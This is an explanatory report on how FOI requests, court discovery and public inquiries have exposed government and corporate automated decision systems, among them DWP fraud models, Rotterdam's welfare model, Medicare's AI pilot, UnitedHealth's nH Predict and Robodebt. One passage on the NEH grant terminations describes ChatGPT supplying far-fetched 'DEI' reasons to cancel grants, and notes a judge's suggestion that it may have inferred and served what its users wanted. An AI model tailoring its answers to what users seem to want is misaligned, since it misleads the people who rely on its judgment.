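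HMRC had until 18 September 2025 to comply with the tribunal's order, according to RPC's *Tribunal orders HMRC to disclose whether it used AI in R&D claims*. *HMRC now required to disclose whether AI was used* (Hussey, 2025) gives a brief second-hand account of HMRC's answer. HMRC's plans for AI included the R&D compliance team, and it was assessing the impact of possible uses, but it gave no details about limiting caseworkers' informal use of AI tools. Hussey, a tax adviser, cautioned in December 2025 that AI use was still unconfirmed. Two years after his request, Elsbury had established that HMRC had plans for AI in R&D compliance, but not whether a person or AI had written the letters.

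### Fifty-one requests to one department

For *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK*, Currie and Spring (2025) collected 51 FOI requests about automated fraud detection to see how the Department for Work and Pensions treats requesters in general. The requests came from WhatDoTheyKnow, a website that sends FOI requests and publishes the replies.

| Requests sent | Total | Fully answered | Partly answered | Refused | Information not held |
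|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018 to May 2022 | 21 | 3 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| July 2022 to February 2023 | 12 | 0 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| July 2023 to December 2024 | 18 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Whole period | 51 | 7 | 24 | 16 | 4 |

Even a full answer could be uninformative. One requester learned only that a data-matching service was separate from the National Fraud Initiative, another government scheme. A reply that information is "not held" can also mislead. The department told two people that it did not use AI to monitor social media, but it later disclosed that it had a team that investigated suspects' social media. Both statements can be true if the staff do this by hand.

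Most of the requests followed a mention in an official document, often a sentence or two in the department's annual report. The 2021–22 report was the first to mention the Advances Model, which scores applications for an advance on Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit. People ask for this loan because their first payment can take up to six weeks. Four requests about the department's fraud models followed between 8 and 15 July 2022.

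The department usually cited section 31 when it refused requests, but it also gave several other reasons. It cited national security in two replies to general questions about fraud analytics. It cited commercial interests when it refused to release information about the Advances Model, which its own staff had built. It had published its guide for fraud investigators until 2024, but it rejected a request for the guide as vexatious. It explained that the guide was no longer a single document and was now on an internal website.

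People who asked for named documents were more successful than those who asked general questions. Between July 2019 and August 2021, people obtained lightly redacted papers through four such requests, including agreements to share data with the Land Registry and the Student Loans Company. But in autumn 2020 the department refused three precise requests for training manuals, impact assessments and other documents about its new risk and intelligence service.

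Some requesters also had to persist to get documents. In February 2022 someone asked for the impact assessments of that service. The department first said finding them would cost too much, but released eight heavily redacted ones after a complaint to the ICO. The correspondence lasted a year. Three other requesters got documents only after complaining to the ICO.

People who complain may also write better requests, so this alone would not prove that complaining works. The department's different responses to requests for the same papers are better evidence. It refused two people an impact assessment of the Advances Model and gave two others redacted assessments after they complained. A later requester, who also complained to the ICO, got a much less redacted version of one of those assessments.

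Currie and Spring combined disclosures to inform the public, an approach they call a "good faith mosaic". The name plays on the "mosaic effect", the danger that people will combine harmless disclosures to cause harm. The researchers arranged the requests by date, read the 44 documents that the department had released, and compared these with its annual reports, parliamentary answers and news stories. They could also compare three versions of one document in which officials had blacked out different passages.

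Together, the pieces describe the Advances Model, which the department's own staff built, trained on past applications and put into use in May 2022. Applications with high scores go to a caseworker, who either approves payment or asks for more information. The department also sends caseworkers a random sample of other applications without telling them which are which. This is a sensible check, because caseworkers might be more suspicious of an application if they knew the model had flagged it.

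The researchers learned of four more models in trials. These looked for undeclared partners, misreported self-employed earnings, housing errors and undeclared savings. The department answered a December 2023 request for the models' impact assessments by claiming that this work had "not commenced". By mid-March 2024 another requester had received assessments of all four. Officials may have written them in the meantime, and a request can fail just because someone sends it too early.

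The department released the most important document in response to a request made in August 2024. This internal analysis, from February 2024, found that the Advances Model was biased by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department already had it when it refused two earlier requests for such an analysis. It never released a fairness analysis of its data matching, which compares claimants' records with those of other agencies, and it refused to disclose the Advances Model's error rate.

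The study covers only requests that were made through one website and matched a few search terms, so its success rates may not apply to requests that lawyers or journalists send directly to the department. Its method also can't reveal a system that no official document has mentioned and nobody has asked about.

### Rotterdam

Reporters at Lighthouse Reports sought the code, trained model and training data of a welfare fraud system so that they could test it themselves. They made more than 100 requests in a dozen countries, according to their article *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023), though the team's account for the Pulitzer Center refers to eight European countries. Of the dozens of cities they contacted, only Rotterdam was willing to share its code.

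From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam ranked its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients with a machine learning model it had built with the consulting firm Accenture. Each year it investigated the 1,000 or so people with the highest scores. The model used 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills, whether the person played sports and the length of their last romantic relationship.

The city released its source code, list of inputs, performance evaluations and data scientists' handbook fairly readily, but the reporters noticed that the trained model file was missing. The source code showed how the developers had built the system. Without the model, however, the reporters could not calculate anyone's score or see how much each input mattered.

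The reporters spent a year trying to get the model from the city, which argued that fraudsters could use it to cheat. The reporters replied that people can't change most of its inputs, or can barely change them, and that the most influential input was age. They called the city's argument "completely baseless". That goes a little too far, because the inputs also included how often someone had emailed the city, which anyone could change. But the city could have withheld a few such details and released the rest of the model.

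The reporters negotiated with officials during the appeal and sent new requests whenever the city stopped responding. The city offered artificial data for training a similar model, and separately agreed to let them run tests on the real data on an offline computer in its basement, but neither plan worked out. An independent committee heard the appeal in September 2022. Days later, before the committee ruled, Rotterdam agreed to hand over the model file.

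The reporters believe they would never have got the file without the negotiations. Rotterdam was also more open than other cities from the start and faced a possible court case. It had stopped using the model in 2021, which probably helped too, since nobody could game a system that was no longer running.

Feathers explains that city officials accidentally released the training data by leaving it in the source code of charts showing how the values of each input were distributed. The reporters could have run their tests without the data, but it made the tests more reliable. Such training data is hard to get legitimately because it holds personal details of welfare recipients, which an authority has good reason to protect even when its arguments about fraud are weak.

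With the model, the reporters could change one input at a time and see how the score changed. They found that the model discriminated by ethnicity, age, gender and parenthood, and gave especially high scores to single mothers from migrant backgrounds. Experts they consulted judged it little better than choosing people at random. Rotterdam called the results "pertinent, instructive and partly recognizable".

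The FOI requests had revealed how the system worked, but even with the complete model, the reporters could not tell whom the city had investigated because of a score. They asked welfare recipients to request their own scores and data under the GDPR, which connected the system to particular people. The findings did not appear until March 2023, six years after the city began using the model and two years after it stopped.

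### Medicare's AI pilot

FOI requests can also reveal more about a system that a government has already announced. On 1 January 2026 Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, began a pilot called WISeR in six states. Doctors there now need advance approval for certain treatments to be sure that Medicare will pay. Six private companies use AI to help assess the applications, and earn a share of the money saved when Medicare does not pay. Medicare's administrator had announced the pilot in 2025, as EFF noted, so people knew that the system existed but not how well it worked.

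EFF asked the agency in charge, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), for records on 29 January. The request, set out in EFF's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violation of the Freedom of Information Act* (2026), shows how published documents can help a requester ask precise questions. CMS mentioned on a web page that "quality scores" affected the companies' pay, so EFF asked how CMS calculated them. CMS had told companies in its invitation that it would judge applicants against standard criteria, so EFF asked for the criteria and cited the page. EFF also looked through CMS's public log of FOI requests and asked for everything the agency had sent to two earlier requesters.

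CMS acknowledged the request on 14 February. By 24 March it had released nothing and listed its expected response date as "Undetermined". EFF sued the next day. In September 2026, almost eight months after the request, EFF published about 1,000 pages of records from the lawsuit. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) announced over 800 more on 27 October.

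The first batch of records showed that the companies often missed the 72-hour response target and one request had waited 83 days. Two companies turned down more than 20,000 requests in three months. That number does not show how many refusals were wrong, especially since the pilot covers treatments that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud. The records also included the payment rules, under which poor quality scores reduce a company's pay by only 5% to 10%.

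According to one document, Innovaccer, the company responsible for Ohio, told CMS about a month before the pilot's launch that it would automatically approve every request until its software was ready. AI may therefore not have been judging Ohio patients' treatment from the first day.

In letters from the October batch, CMS challenged four of the six companies about their performance. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some 23 days old. CMS also questioned "denial patterns" at Virtix Health in Washington state. Genzeon took responsibility for its backlog, and Zyter, in Arizona, blamed technical problems that it said had not affected clinical reviews. Hanson points out that the letters do not prove that patients lost treatment they needed. A human clinician must review every denial, and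 a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins an appeal.

The records contain far more about the companies' performance than about their AI. EFF had asked for tests of accuracy, bias and invented information, but the list of released records on its case page includes no results from such tests. CMS may still release some, or it may never have received any. Because of the requests, the public now has a detailed account of delays, payments and denials as well as a general announcement, but outsiders still can't tell how much a company's software influences the clinician who signs a refusal.

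### Why companies are harder to reach

FOI laws generally apply to public bodies. An airline that sets fares with AI, or a private employer that scores applicants, can ignore a request that a government department would have to answer. A company's documents become available mainly when it sends them to a public body. For example, CMS released the applications of 66 companies that wanted to take part in WISeR, including 60 that it did not choose.

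Even when a company works for a government agency, the agency may not have the most useful records. An agency that rents a scoring service might receive only the scores, while the supplier keeps the code and test results. The agency could avoid this by requiring copies in the contract, but it would have to plan for that before anyone requested the records.

If the agency does have the records, the supplier's trade secrets are a common reason for refusal. American agencies regularly refuse Feathers's requests on this ground. Officials and appeals bodies in the United States have treated the most detailed information about privately built algorithms as secret, even when a company built them only to do government work. Feathers usually doesn't ask for code or training data.

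Lawyers challenging MiDAS in Michigan learned most of what they know about its design from lawsuits. Ten years after the state introduced it, Tony Paris, who had represented many of the people it accused, still did not know whether he had seen the actual algorithm.

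## Evidence disclosed in court cases

Unlike an FOI request, a lawsuit can make a private company disclose its documents. Some lawsuits only enforce an FOI request, as EFF's did, but most of the cases below began with a decision that somebody wanted reversed, such as a lost grant, a rejected job application or a refusal to pay for care.

### How a lawsuit forces disclosure

In an American federal court, evidence about a system can come out at five stages.

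1. The claimant files a complaint, which sets out the facts and the laws that the defendant allegedly broke. The defendant usually asks the judge to dismiss it, and sometimes confirms or denies using a system when it does so.
2. If the case survives, discovery begins. Each side asks the other for documents and sends written questions, such as "Who designed the software?"
3. Lawyers question witnesses under oath in sessions called depositions, usually months before any trial.
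4. Experts may inspect the software itself, often on a computer that the supplier controls and after promising to keep what they see secret.
5. Each side files its best evidence with the court to support its arguments. The public can usually read it from then on.

The judge decides how far discovery goes. The evidence must be relevant to a claim or defence, and the cost of producing it must be reasonable for the case. The party requesting a document must first show that it is relevant. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), from a case about the insurer UnitedHealth, repeats a common warning against "fishing expeditions".

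Challenges to government decisions often go through judicial review instead. An American court then normally looks only at the agency's file on the decision, known as the administrative record. This is cheaper than discovery, but the agency compiles the file and can leave things out. British courts rarely order full disclosure either, and rely on a public authority's duty to be candid with the court.

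### Stating a case before seeing the evidence

A claimant in an American court gets no discovery until the complaint passes a plausibility test, which requires enough facts for a judge to infer that the defendant may well have broken the law. The rule makes sense because discovery is expensive and a company could otherwise have to open its files to anyone with a hunch. But the proof that a machine made a decision is usually in those files, and the claimant may need some of it to get access to the rest.

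Derek Mobley, who sued Workday, had only circumstantial evidence, such as a rejection that arrived at 1:50 a.m. He had also applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform without success, according to The Deep Dive's *Federal Court Orders Workday to Reveal Employers in AI Hiring Discrimination Case*. A judge dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 but let most of an amended version go ahead that July. The time on an email would be weak evidence at trial, but it is more useful in a complaint, which only has to be plausible.

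Mobley also knew which company to sue because he had applied through Workday's platform. If an employer takes applications on its own website and scores CVs with software that applicants can't see, they might never learn who supplied it.

People can avoid the problem by suing over the decision without mentioning a machine. The defendant must then justify the decision and may reveal the software in doing so. But if Daniel, the claimant in the earlier example, appealed against the refusal of his rent claim, the tribunal would mainly consider whether he was entitled to the money. He could produce the missing document and win without anyone mentioning the fraud model.

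### The humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a US federal agency that funds research, books, archives and museum projects. In the first three days of April 2025, the government ended more than 1,400 of its grants, worth over $100 million. One version of the termination letter said that the agency was moving its money "in a new direction in furtherance of the President's agenda". It carried the typed signature of the acting chairman, Michael McDonald, and nothing in it indicated that software had played a part.

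In May, the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS) and two other scholarly associations sued, as did a second group made up of the Authors Guild and several scholars who had lost grants. They argued that the government had punished them for their views and that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team in the president's office, had no authority to cancel the grants. In July, Judge Colleen McMahon put the terminations on hold because the free speech argument was likely to succeed. The groups had not yet shown that they were likely to win on DOGE's authority.

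The government then produced its file on the decision, which contained 27 documents, all from the NEH. McMahon (2026) notes in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* that the file did not give the criteria for choosing grants, identify the people who applied them, or mention keyword searches or AI. If she had accepted the file as complete, ChatGPT might never have come up in the case.

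But the file contained nothing from DOGE, even though McDonald had already sworn that DOGE staff helped choose the grants, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. The file also lacked email attachments and a shared spreadsheet that officials had used for the review. On 18 December 2025, McMahon ordered the government to produce the whole record, including DOGE's part.

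The government handed over about 3,700 more documents in January 2026, and the plaintiffs' lawyers questioned four officials between 23 and 30 January. The public learned the details on 6 March, eleven months after the terminations, when the plaintiffs asked for judgment and ACLS put the main documents online (ACLS, 2026).

#### What the documents contained

NEH staff first rated grants as high, medium or low for their connection with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and other subjects that the president had ordered agencies to stop funding. They marked some grants "N/A" because they saw no connection. Justin Fox, a DOGE employee, then used ChatGPT to look for reasons to end more grants.

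Fox submitted 1,162 short project descriptions to ChatGPT, each with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The prompt required an answer of fewer than 120 characters that began with "Yes." or "No." and included a brief explanation. It also prohibited the phrases "this initiative" and "this description". Omitting them would have made the answers read more like a person's notes.

Many of ChatGPT's answers were absurd. It flagged a North Carolina museum's grant to replace its heating and air conditioning. *DOGE cancelled a $349,000 grant to replace a museum's HVAC* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes the reason it gave, which was that better storage conditions would help to give "greater access to diverse audiences". ChatGPT also flagged the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany and an edition of the laws of ancient Rome.

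McMahon suggested that ChatGPT might have inferred that its users wanted reasons to cancel grants and supplied them. That is possible, but ChatGPT flagged only two of the 11 grants for heating and cooling equipment that Rogelberg counted. Asking whether a project relates "at all" to something as broad as diversity would produce many positive answers even without such an inference.

According to the judgment, the government identified 1,057 grants as related to DEI in this way and ended them for that reason alone. ChatGPT may not have picked out all of them, because Fox's final lists combined its answers with the NEH staff's ratings, and he marked every grant that the staff had flagged as DEI.

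#### What the depositions added

The spreadsheet contained the question and the answers, but the lawyers needed testimony to learn how the officials had used them. Fox testified that he had not defined DEI for ChatGPT and did not know how it understood the term. His colleague Nate Cavanaugh confirmed that they had not read the grant applications. Fox described ChatGPT's answers as an "intermediary step", but the government could not identify a case in which he had disagreed with an answer and spared the grant.

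McDonald, whose name was on the letters, testified that he had not known about the use of ChatGPT and did not think AI was suitable for choosing which grants to end. He had seen the explanations in a column headed "DEI Rationale" and had objected to some of them by email, but he did not know where they came from. If a scholar had asked him in April 2025 whether AI had been involved, he could have given the wrong answer in good faith. An FOI request to the NEH alone might have failed for the same reason.

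McDonald's emails also showed that Fox had made the decision to cancel the grants. "As you've made clear, it's your decision", McDonald wrote to him. Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox had rejected McDonald's recommendation to spare some grants. Fox had sent the letters himself, from an address outside the NEH's official email system.

#### The ruling

On 7 May 2026, McMahon ruled that the terminations had violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no authority to make them. She ordered the government to withdraw the termination letters but did not order it to pay the grants immediately. The government appealed on 6 July.

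The government argued that any discrimination between viewpoints came from ChatGPT. McMahon rejected this, writing that "ChatGPT was the Government's chosen instrument for purposes of this project". Fox had chosen the tool and written the question, and DOGE had adopted the answers.

The plaintiffs might have won without the evidence about AI. McMahon had found their free speech argument likely to succeed before anyone mentioned ChatGPT, and the emails and testimony about who gave the orders would have been damaging even if Fox had read every application himself. The AI evidence helped most with the equal protection claim, which the plaintiffs added after discovery. They had sued to get their grants back, and learned about the chatbot because they needed to know how the government had chosen whose grants to cut.

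### Arkansas, Houston and Canada

Lawsuits have also exposed faults in systems that people already knew about. In 2016, Arkansas began using an algorithm to set disabled people's hours of home care, which nurses had previously set. Some people lost many hours a week although their condition had not improved. Legal Aid of Arkansas sued, and during the case its lawyers discovered that the software left out some problems related to diabetes and handled cerebral palsy incorrectly. The cerebral palsy error affected hundreds of people. In 2018 a state judge ruled against the system, but as in the humanities case, the ruling was not based on the most revealing evidence. The judge ruled that Arkansas had not given the public proper notice of the change.

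Houston's school district rated teachers with software from SAS that estimated each teacher's effect on pupils' test results. Teachers could lose their jobs over a low score, but SAS treated its method as a trade secret and did not share it even with the district. When the teachers' union sued, its expert got limited access to the software, but not enough to recalculate anyone's score.

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), Judge Stephen Smith let the teachers take their claim to trial because they had no way to check their scores for mistakes. He did not think this entitled them to the trade secrets of SAS, the company that calculated the scores. If the method had to stay secret, the district could stop using the scores to dismiss teachers. The district settled later that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify.

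In Canada, immigration lawyers learned about Chinook, the spreadsheet tool for processing visa applications, largely from a 2021 affidavit in which a government official defended the refusal of a study permit. An affidavit is sworn, so it is stronger evidence than a press release, but the side that files it chooses what to include. Later applicants learned the tool's name and general purpose from the affidavit, but not how officials had used it in their own cases.

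### What Workday has had to disclose

Mobley claims that Workday's software discriminated against him by race, age and disability. Four other applicants over 40 have joined his age claim. They allege that they applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday and almost never got an interview, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*. In that order, issued in May 2025, Judge Rita Lin let them invite other older applicants to join.

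To find those applicants, the plaintiffs needed to know which employers had switched on the AI features. Workday argued that the case should not cover people whom employers had assessed with HiredScore, a product Workday had acquired. Lin disagreed, and in July 2025 she ordered Workday to list the customers that had enabled those features. HR Dive reports that she later gave Workday until 10 September to provide a list of employers to an administrator. She did not require the company to disclose its full customer list.

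A rejected applicant could learn from such a list that an employer had the software switched on, but not that the software had marked them down. The employers may hold that evidence. Under one plan filed in the case, the parties would ask Workday's customers whether the software had recommended each person who joined the lawsuit. The plaintiffs would then have to show that it had not recommended them.

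The plaintiffs also wanted the data that Workday had used to test its software for bias. A magistrate judge refused their request on 29 May 2026 (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). Attorney-client privilege covered the data because Workday's lawyers had selected it and used the results.

A sensible argument for this rule is that a company that had to hand its tests to opponents might decide not to test at all. But the rule also gives companies a reason to run every potentially embarrassing test through their lawyers. It leaves the plaintiffs to repeat work that Workday has already done, which they can do only if they get enough data about applicants and outcomes. New York City's hiring law, by contrast, requires employers to publish a summary of each bias audit.

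### What UnitedHealth has had to disclose

In a lawsuit filed in November 2023, patients and their families allege that the US health insurer UnitedHealth used software called nH Predict to cut off payment for care. The software estimates how long patients will need care after they leave hospital. UnitedHealth denies that the software makes coverage decisions.

Federal law blocked several of the patients' claims, but their claim for breach of contract could continue. Their insurance documents promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. If software made them instead, UnitedHealth may have broken that promise. Because this claim depends on who made the decisions, it is an unusually direct route to evidence about automation.

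In August 2025, UnitedHealth asked the court to consider first whether nH Predict had replaced doctors in the decisions about the patients named in the lawsuit, so that it could seek judgment on that point before any wider discovery. The court refused. Answering that question first would have cost much less than searching years of company records, but if UnitedHealth had won on those few cases, the patients would never have seen how it used the software on everyone else.

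On 9 March 2026, the court ruled on a long list of documents and names that the patients wanted.

| Subject | UnitedHealth must hand over | UnitedHealth may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| The software | Documents on its development, use, goals and expected benefits; the names of its developers | Source code, data, rules and the medical guidelines behind it |
| Policies | How it assesses claims for skilled nursing care, and staff training, since January 2017 | Policies for types of facility where it does not use nH Predict |
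| Money | Expected savings on care from buying naviHealth, the company that runs the software | Its general revenue, profits and value |
| Staff | Evaluation, pay and discipline records for staff who recommend how much care patients get | Discipline records for all other naviHealth employees |
| Oversight | Its AI Review Board's work on nH Predict, the board's members, and related government investigations | Internal investigations of other algorithms |

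The staff records may be the most useful, because evaluations and disciplinary files could show whether managers punished staff who departed from the software's estimate. If they did, a doctor might sign every refusal and still have little real choice. The request for older documents also matters, because the patients can compare decisions before and after July 2019, when UnitedHealth says it began using nH Predict. The judge cited a Senate investigation that found the company's refusal rate for this kind of care more than doubled after the change.

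The court let UnitedHealth withhold the source code because the contract claim is about who made the decisions, and the code would not show that. The patients could therefore win without learning how nH Predict weighs a patient's age or diagnosis, or how often its estimates are wrong. Those details would have been much easier to request in a discrimination case.

UnitedHealth had to hand over the documents by 30 March. InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* reports that the company got another month because some records went back nearly nine years. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) then gave the patients until 14 September to submit expert evidence for a class action. In August, the two sides were disputing whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence more than a year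 after the deadline for doing so, according to Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave* (2026). Almost three years after the lawsuit began, the court had not decided whether nH Predict had taken over the doctors' role.

### What keeps the evidence from the public

In discovery, each side in a lawsuit gives documents to the other, but the public may never see them. A judge can issue a protective order that limits who may read them, sometimes to lawyers and experts only. The patients in the UnitedHealth lawsuit may therefore learn much about nH Predict that other patients with the same kind of refusal letter cannot.

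Companies have good arguments for confidentiality, because they were compelled to hand over the documents, which may contain trade secrets and other people's medical records or job applications. Protective orders also help claimants, because a company that trusts the court to keep its documents private has less reason to fight over each one. The main drawback is that the next person harmed by the same system has to seek the same evidence again.

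American courts generally require a good reason for restricting access to discovery material, and a stronger one for sealing a document that a judge relies on to decide the case. Both rules were at issue in the humanities case, where the government wanted to keep two staff lists and an official's text messages confidential. Judge McMahon refused because they were among the papers she would use to decide the case.

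The government also objected when the plaintiffs posted videos of the depositions on YouTube in March 2026. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, McMahon first told the plaintiffs to take the videos down, then allowed them back on 23 March. The witnesses had testified about their work as public officials, which weakened their claim to privacy, and the government had not shown that publication would cause a specific and serious injury. McMahon also doubted that an order would stop other people from sharing the videos. A company protecting a valuable design would have had a better argument than officials whose conduct was embarrassing.

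Trade secrets rarely protect a company completely in court, but they often keep claimants from getting the software. In Houston, the expert could examine it only under tight limits. A settlement freed the teachers from the scores, and SAS kept its secrets. This compromise is reasonable when the claimant mainly wants a decision reversed, but less satisfactory for anyone who wants to know whether the same software works elsewhere.

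Disclosure of evidence can end when a case settles. The two sides may agree to keep the terms private and to return or destroy the documents. A claimant who needs money has little reason to refuse, even if thousands of other people would have learned about the system through a trial.

Many American employment contracts and apps' terms of use require people to take complaints to a private arbitrator instead of to court. Arbitration is often quicker and cheaper than a lawsuit, and an arbitrator can still order a company to produce documents. But discovery is usually narrower, there is no public file, and the terms often prevent people from bringing a claim as a group. A worker claiming alone over a small loss is unlikely to pay an expert to examine the software.

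Evidence may also disappear before anyone asks for it. A party that expects a lawsuit must keep relevant records. McDonald expected a legal challenge to the terminations, but he testified that he had set messages on Signal, a private messaging app, to delete automatically after "a matter of days". Cavanaugh had used the same app to send DOGE's leaders weekly "deletions scorecards" of cancelled grants. In February 2026, the plaintiffs asked McMahon to assume that the lost messages would have hurt the government's case. Such an assumption can help a claimant win without revealing what the messages said.

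ChatGPT's answers were on record because Fox had put them in a spreadsheet. If he had read them on his screen and typed only "cancel" beside each grant, the 3,700 documents might have contained no trace of the chatbot. To find out about it, the plaintiffs' lawyers would then have had to think to ask him under oath.

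## Legislators, auditors and public inquiries

Legislators, auditors and public inquiries can ask how a system works without accusing anyone of breaking the law, which a claimant in court has to do before seeing any evidence. Some of them can also punish people who refuse to answer or who lie.

### Which powers compel an answer

| Means | Who can use it | What happens after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
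| Written question or letter | A single legislator | Usually nothing except bad publicity |
| Committee hearing | A group of legislators | Witnesses often come voluntarily, and staying away is embarrassing |
| Subpoena or order for documents | A committee or a whole chamber | Contempt proceedings are possible, but a government can claim an exemption and wait |
| Audit | A national or state audit office | The law usually gives auditors a right to an agency's records, but less often to a private company's |
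| Royal commission or similar inquiry | A person or panel that the government appoints | Refusing to answer, or lying, can be a crime |

Any British member of parliament can put a written question to a minister at almost no cost, and the answer goes on the public record. Currie and Spring used such answers in piecing together an account of the benefits department's fraud models. But a minister can reply vaguely, or refuse because finding the answer would cost too much. The member also has to know roughly what to ask.

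A letter from an American legislator has no legal force, so the response depends largely on how much the recipient cares about their reputation. Delta replied to three senators within weeks but left out the numbers they most wanted, while two federal judges told Senator Grassley frankly how AI had got into their rulings.

In many legislatures, a committee needs a majority to issue a subpoena (an order to testify or hand over documents). The opposition has the most reason to investigate a government but often lacks the votes. Auditors depend less on party politics and can examine systems that nobody has complained about. Dutch auditors, for example, checked how complete their government's algorithm register was.

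When an official review helps to stop an automated system, the system has usually had critical media coverage too. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) identified 61 automated systems that governments in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused, cancelled or banned in advance. A critical government review contributed to 12 of these decisions, and almost all of those 12 systems had also been criticised in the media. However, the researchers found some cases through news reports, so they probably missed systems that an auditor stopped without publicity.

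### Robodebt

Australia's government announced the scheme later called Robodebt in its May 2015 budget, as a way to recover welfare overpayments. Outsiders still had to discover that it calculated debts by averaging people's yearly earnings, and that government lawyers had warned about this before it began.

#### Letters and comparisons

The scheme went into full operation in September 2016, and the Department of Human Services was soon sending about 20,000 letters a week telling people to go online and check what their employers had reported to the tax office. Many people confirmed a correct yearly total without knowing that the system would average it and produce a debt. The Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes how officials deliberately left the compliance team's phone number off the letters to push people online. The debt notices did not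 explain the calculation either, so someone who got one might know that the debt was wrong but not why.

People learned more by comparing their cases. In December 2016 and January 2017 they told their stories to journalists, on social media and on a website called #NotMyDebt. Parliament of Australia's *Introduction and background*, the first chapter of a 2017 Senate report, describes how debts often shrank once a specialist looked at them. Michael, from Brisbane, had his cut from $3,000 to $50, and a pensioner named Ian had a $7,000 debt reduced to nothing. Whistleblowers said the department no longer had staff check debts before raising them. In December 2016 the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community organisations, told the minister in a letter that averaging was causing errors.

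Outsiders had identified the faulty method within about four months of the full launch, but they did not know how many people it affected or what the government's lawyers thought of it.

#### The Ombudsman and the first Senate inquiry

Complaints led the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates federal agencies, to open an inquiry in January 2017. Officials at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, sent the Ombudsman a new legal opinion supporting averaging as a last resort, but not a 2014 opinion warning that averaging might be inconsistent with the law.

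When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, officials handed over the 2014 opinion but falsely claimed that the scheme had since changed to deal with the problem. Nine years later, the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) concluded that Serena Wilson, then a deputy secretary of the department, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman.

The Ombudsman's April 2017 report criticised Robodebt's letters and website but concluded that the system's rules accurately reflected the law. Ministers then cited the report against anyone who questioned the scheme's legality, and it made Robodebt harder to challenge. The Ombudsman had seen the most important document but still reached that conclusion, mainly because officials were dishonest. The Royal Commission also thought the officials' explanation made no sense, so a more sceptical investigator might have rejected it.

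A Senate committee examining the robodebt scheme held nine hearings between March and May 2017 and received more than 1,400 emails from individuals. It was able to establish that the scheme had affected at least 200,000 people between November and March, which no recipient could have found out alone. The department told the senators that it had demanded $300 million in six months and recovered $24 million. The committee wanted the scheme halted, but the government rejected its report, according to iTnews' *Govt rejects damning report on DHS' robodebt program*.

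#### Tribunals and courts

Some people appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviews government decisions. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that in 431 cases, the earliest from 2016, tribunal members were not satisfied that debts based on averaged income were accurate, while 114 decisions accepted averaging. The department corrected the individual debts, did not appeal, and went on averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so the public could not see how often it had rejected the method.

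The government found it harder to avoid a ruling on averaging in two Federal Court cases in 2019. In the first, *Masterton*, the department recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule. But the case also led the department to consult the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who concluded in September that averaged income could not prove a debt without further evidence. The government then settled the second case, *Amato*, and agreed to a court declaration to the same effect. On 19 November it announced that it would no longer raise debts from averaged income alone.

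The government later refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts of $1.751 billion. It settled a class action in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start. Outsiders now had proof that the debts were unlawful, but because the case settled, no trial examined which officials had known this, or when.

#### The documents the Senate could not get

A second Senate inquiry sought the government's legal advice on robodebt. In early 2020 the Senate ordered the government to produce it by 24 February, as InnovationAus' *Senate orders release of robodebt advice* reported. Ministers refused. *Robodebt* (2022), a reprint of a chapter from the committee's final report, lists their grounds, which included legal privilege, the secrecy of Cabinet discussions and possible harm to court cases. Governments do need frank legal advice, and this one was defending a class action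 on the same question. But ministers kept refusing after the class action settled, when the litigation was a weaker reason to withhold the advice.

Ministers withheld papers including a memo to the social services minister dated 12 February 2015. The Senate Community Affairs Committee could criticise the refusal but could not get the memo. In *Accountability and justice* (May 2022), it called for a Royal Commission, which can compel evidence.

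#### The Royal Commission

The government lost an election that month, and its successor set up the Royal Commission in August. The commission issued 180 notices to produce documents and 200 to give information. The government handed over more than 958,000 documents, and 115 witnesses gave evidence.

These papers showed how the averaging had stayed hidden inside the government. The February 2015 memo had warned the minister, Scott Morrison, that the plan would need a change in the law. By 3 March, officials had drafted a proposal for Cabinet stating that no change was needed. The proposal did not mention averaging, so the Cabinet approved the scheme without being told how it would calculate debts. The commission also found that an outside law firm had advised in an August 2018 draft opinion that averaging was not permissible, but that nobody had asked the firm to finish the opinion.

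The commission reported in July 2023, almost seven years after the full launch. It could force ministers and officials to give evidence, but it existed only because a new government was willing to investigate the old one.

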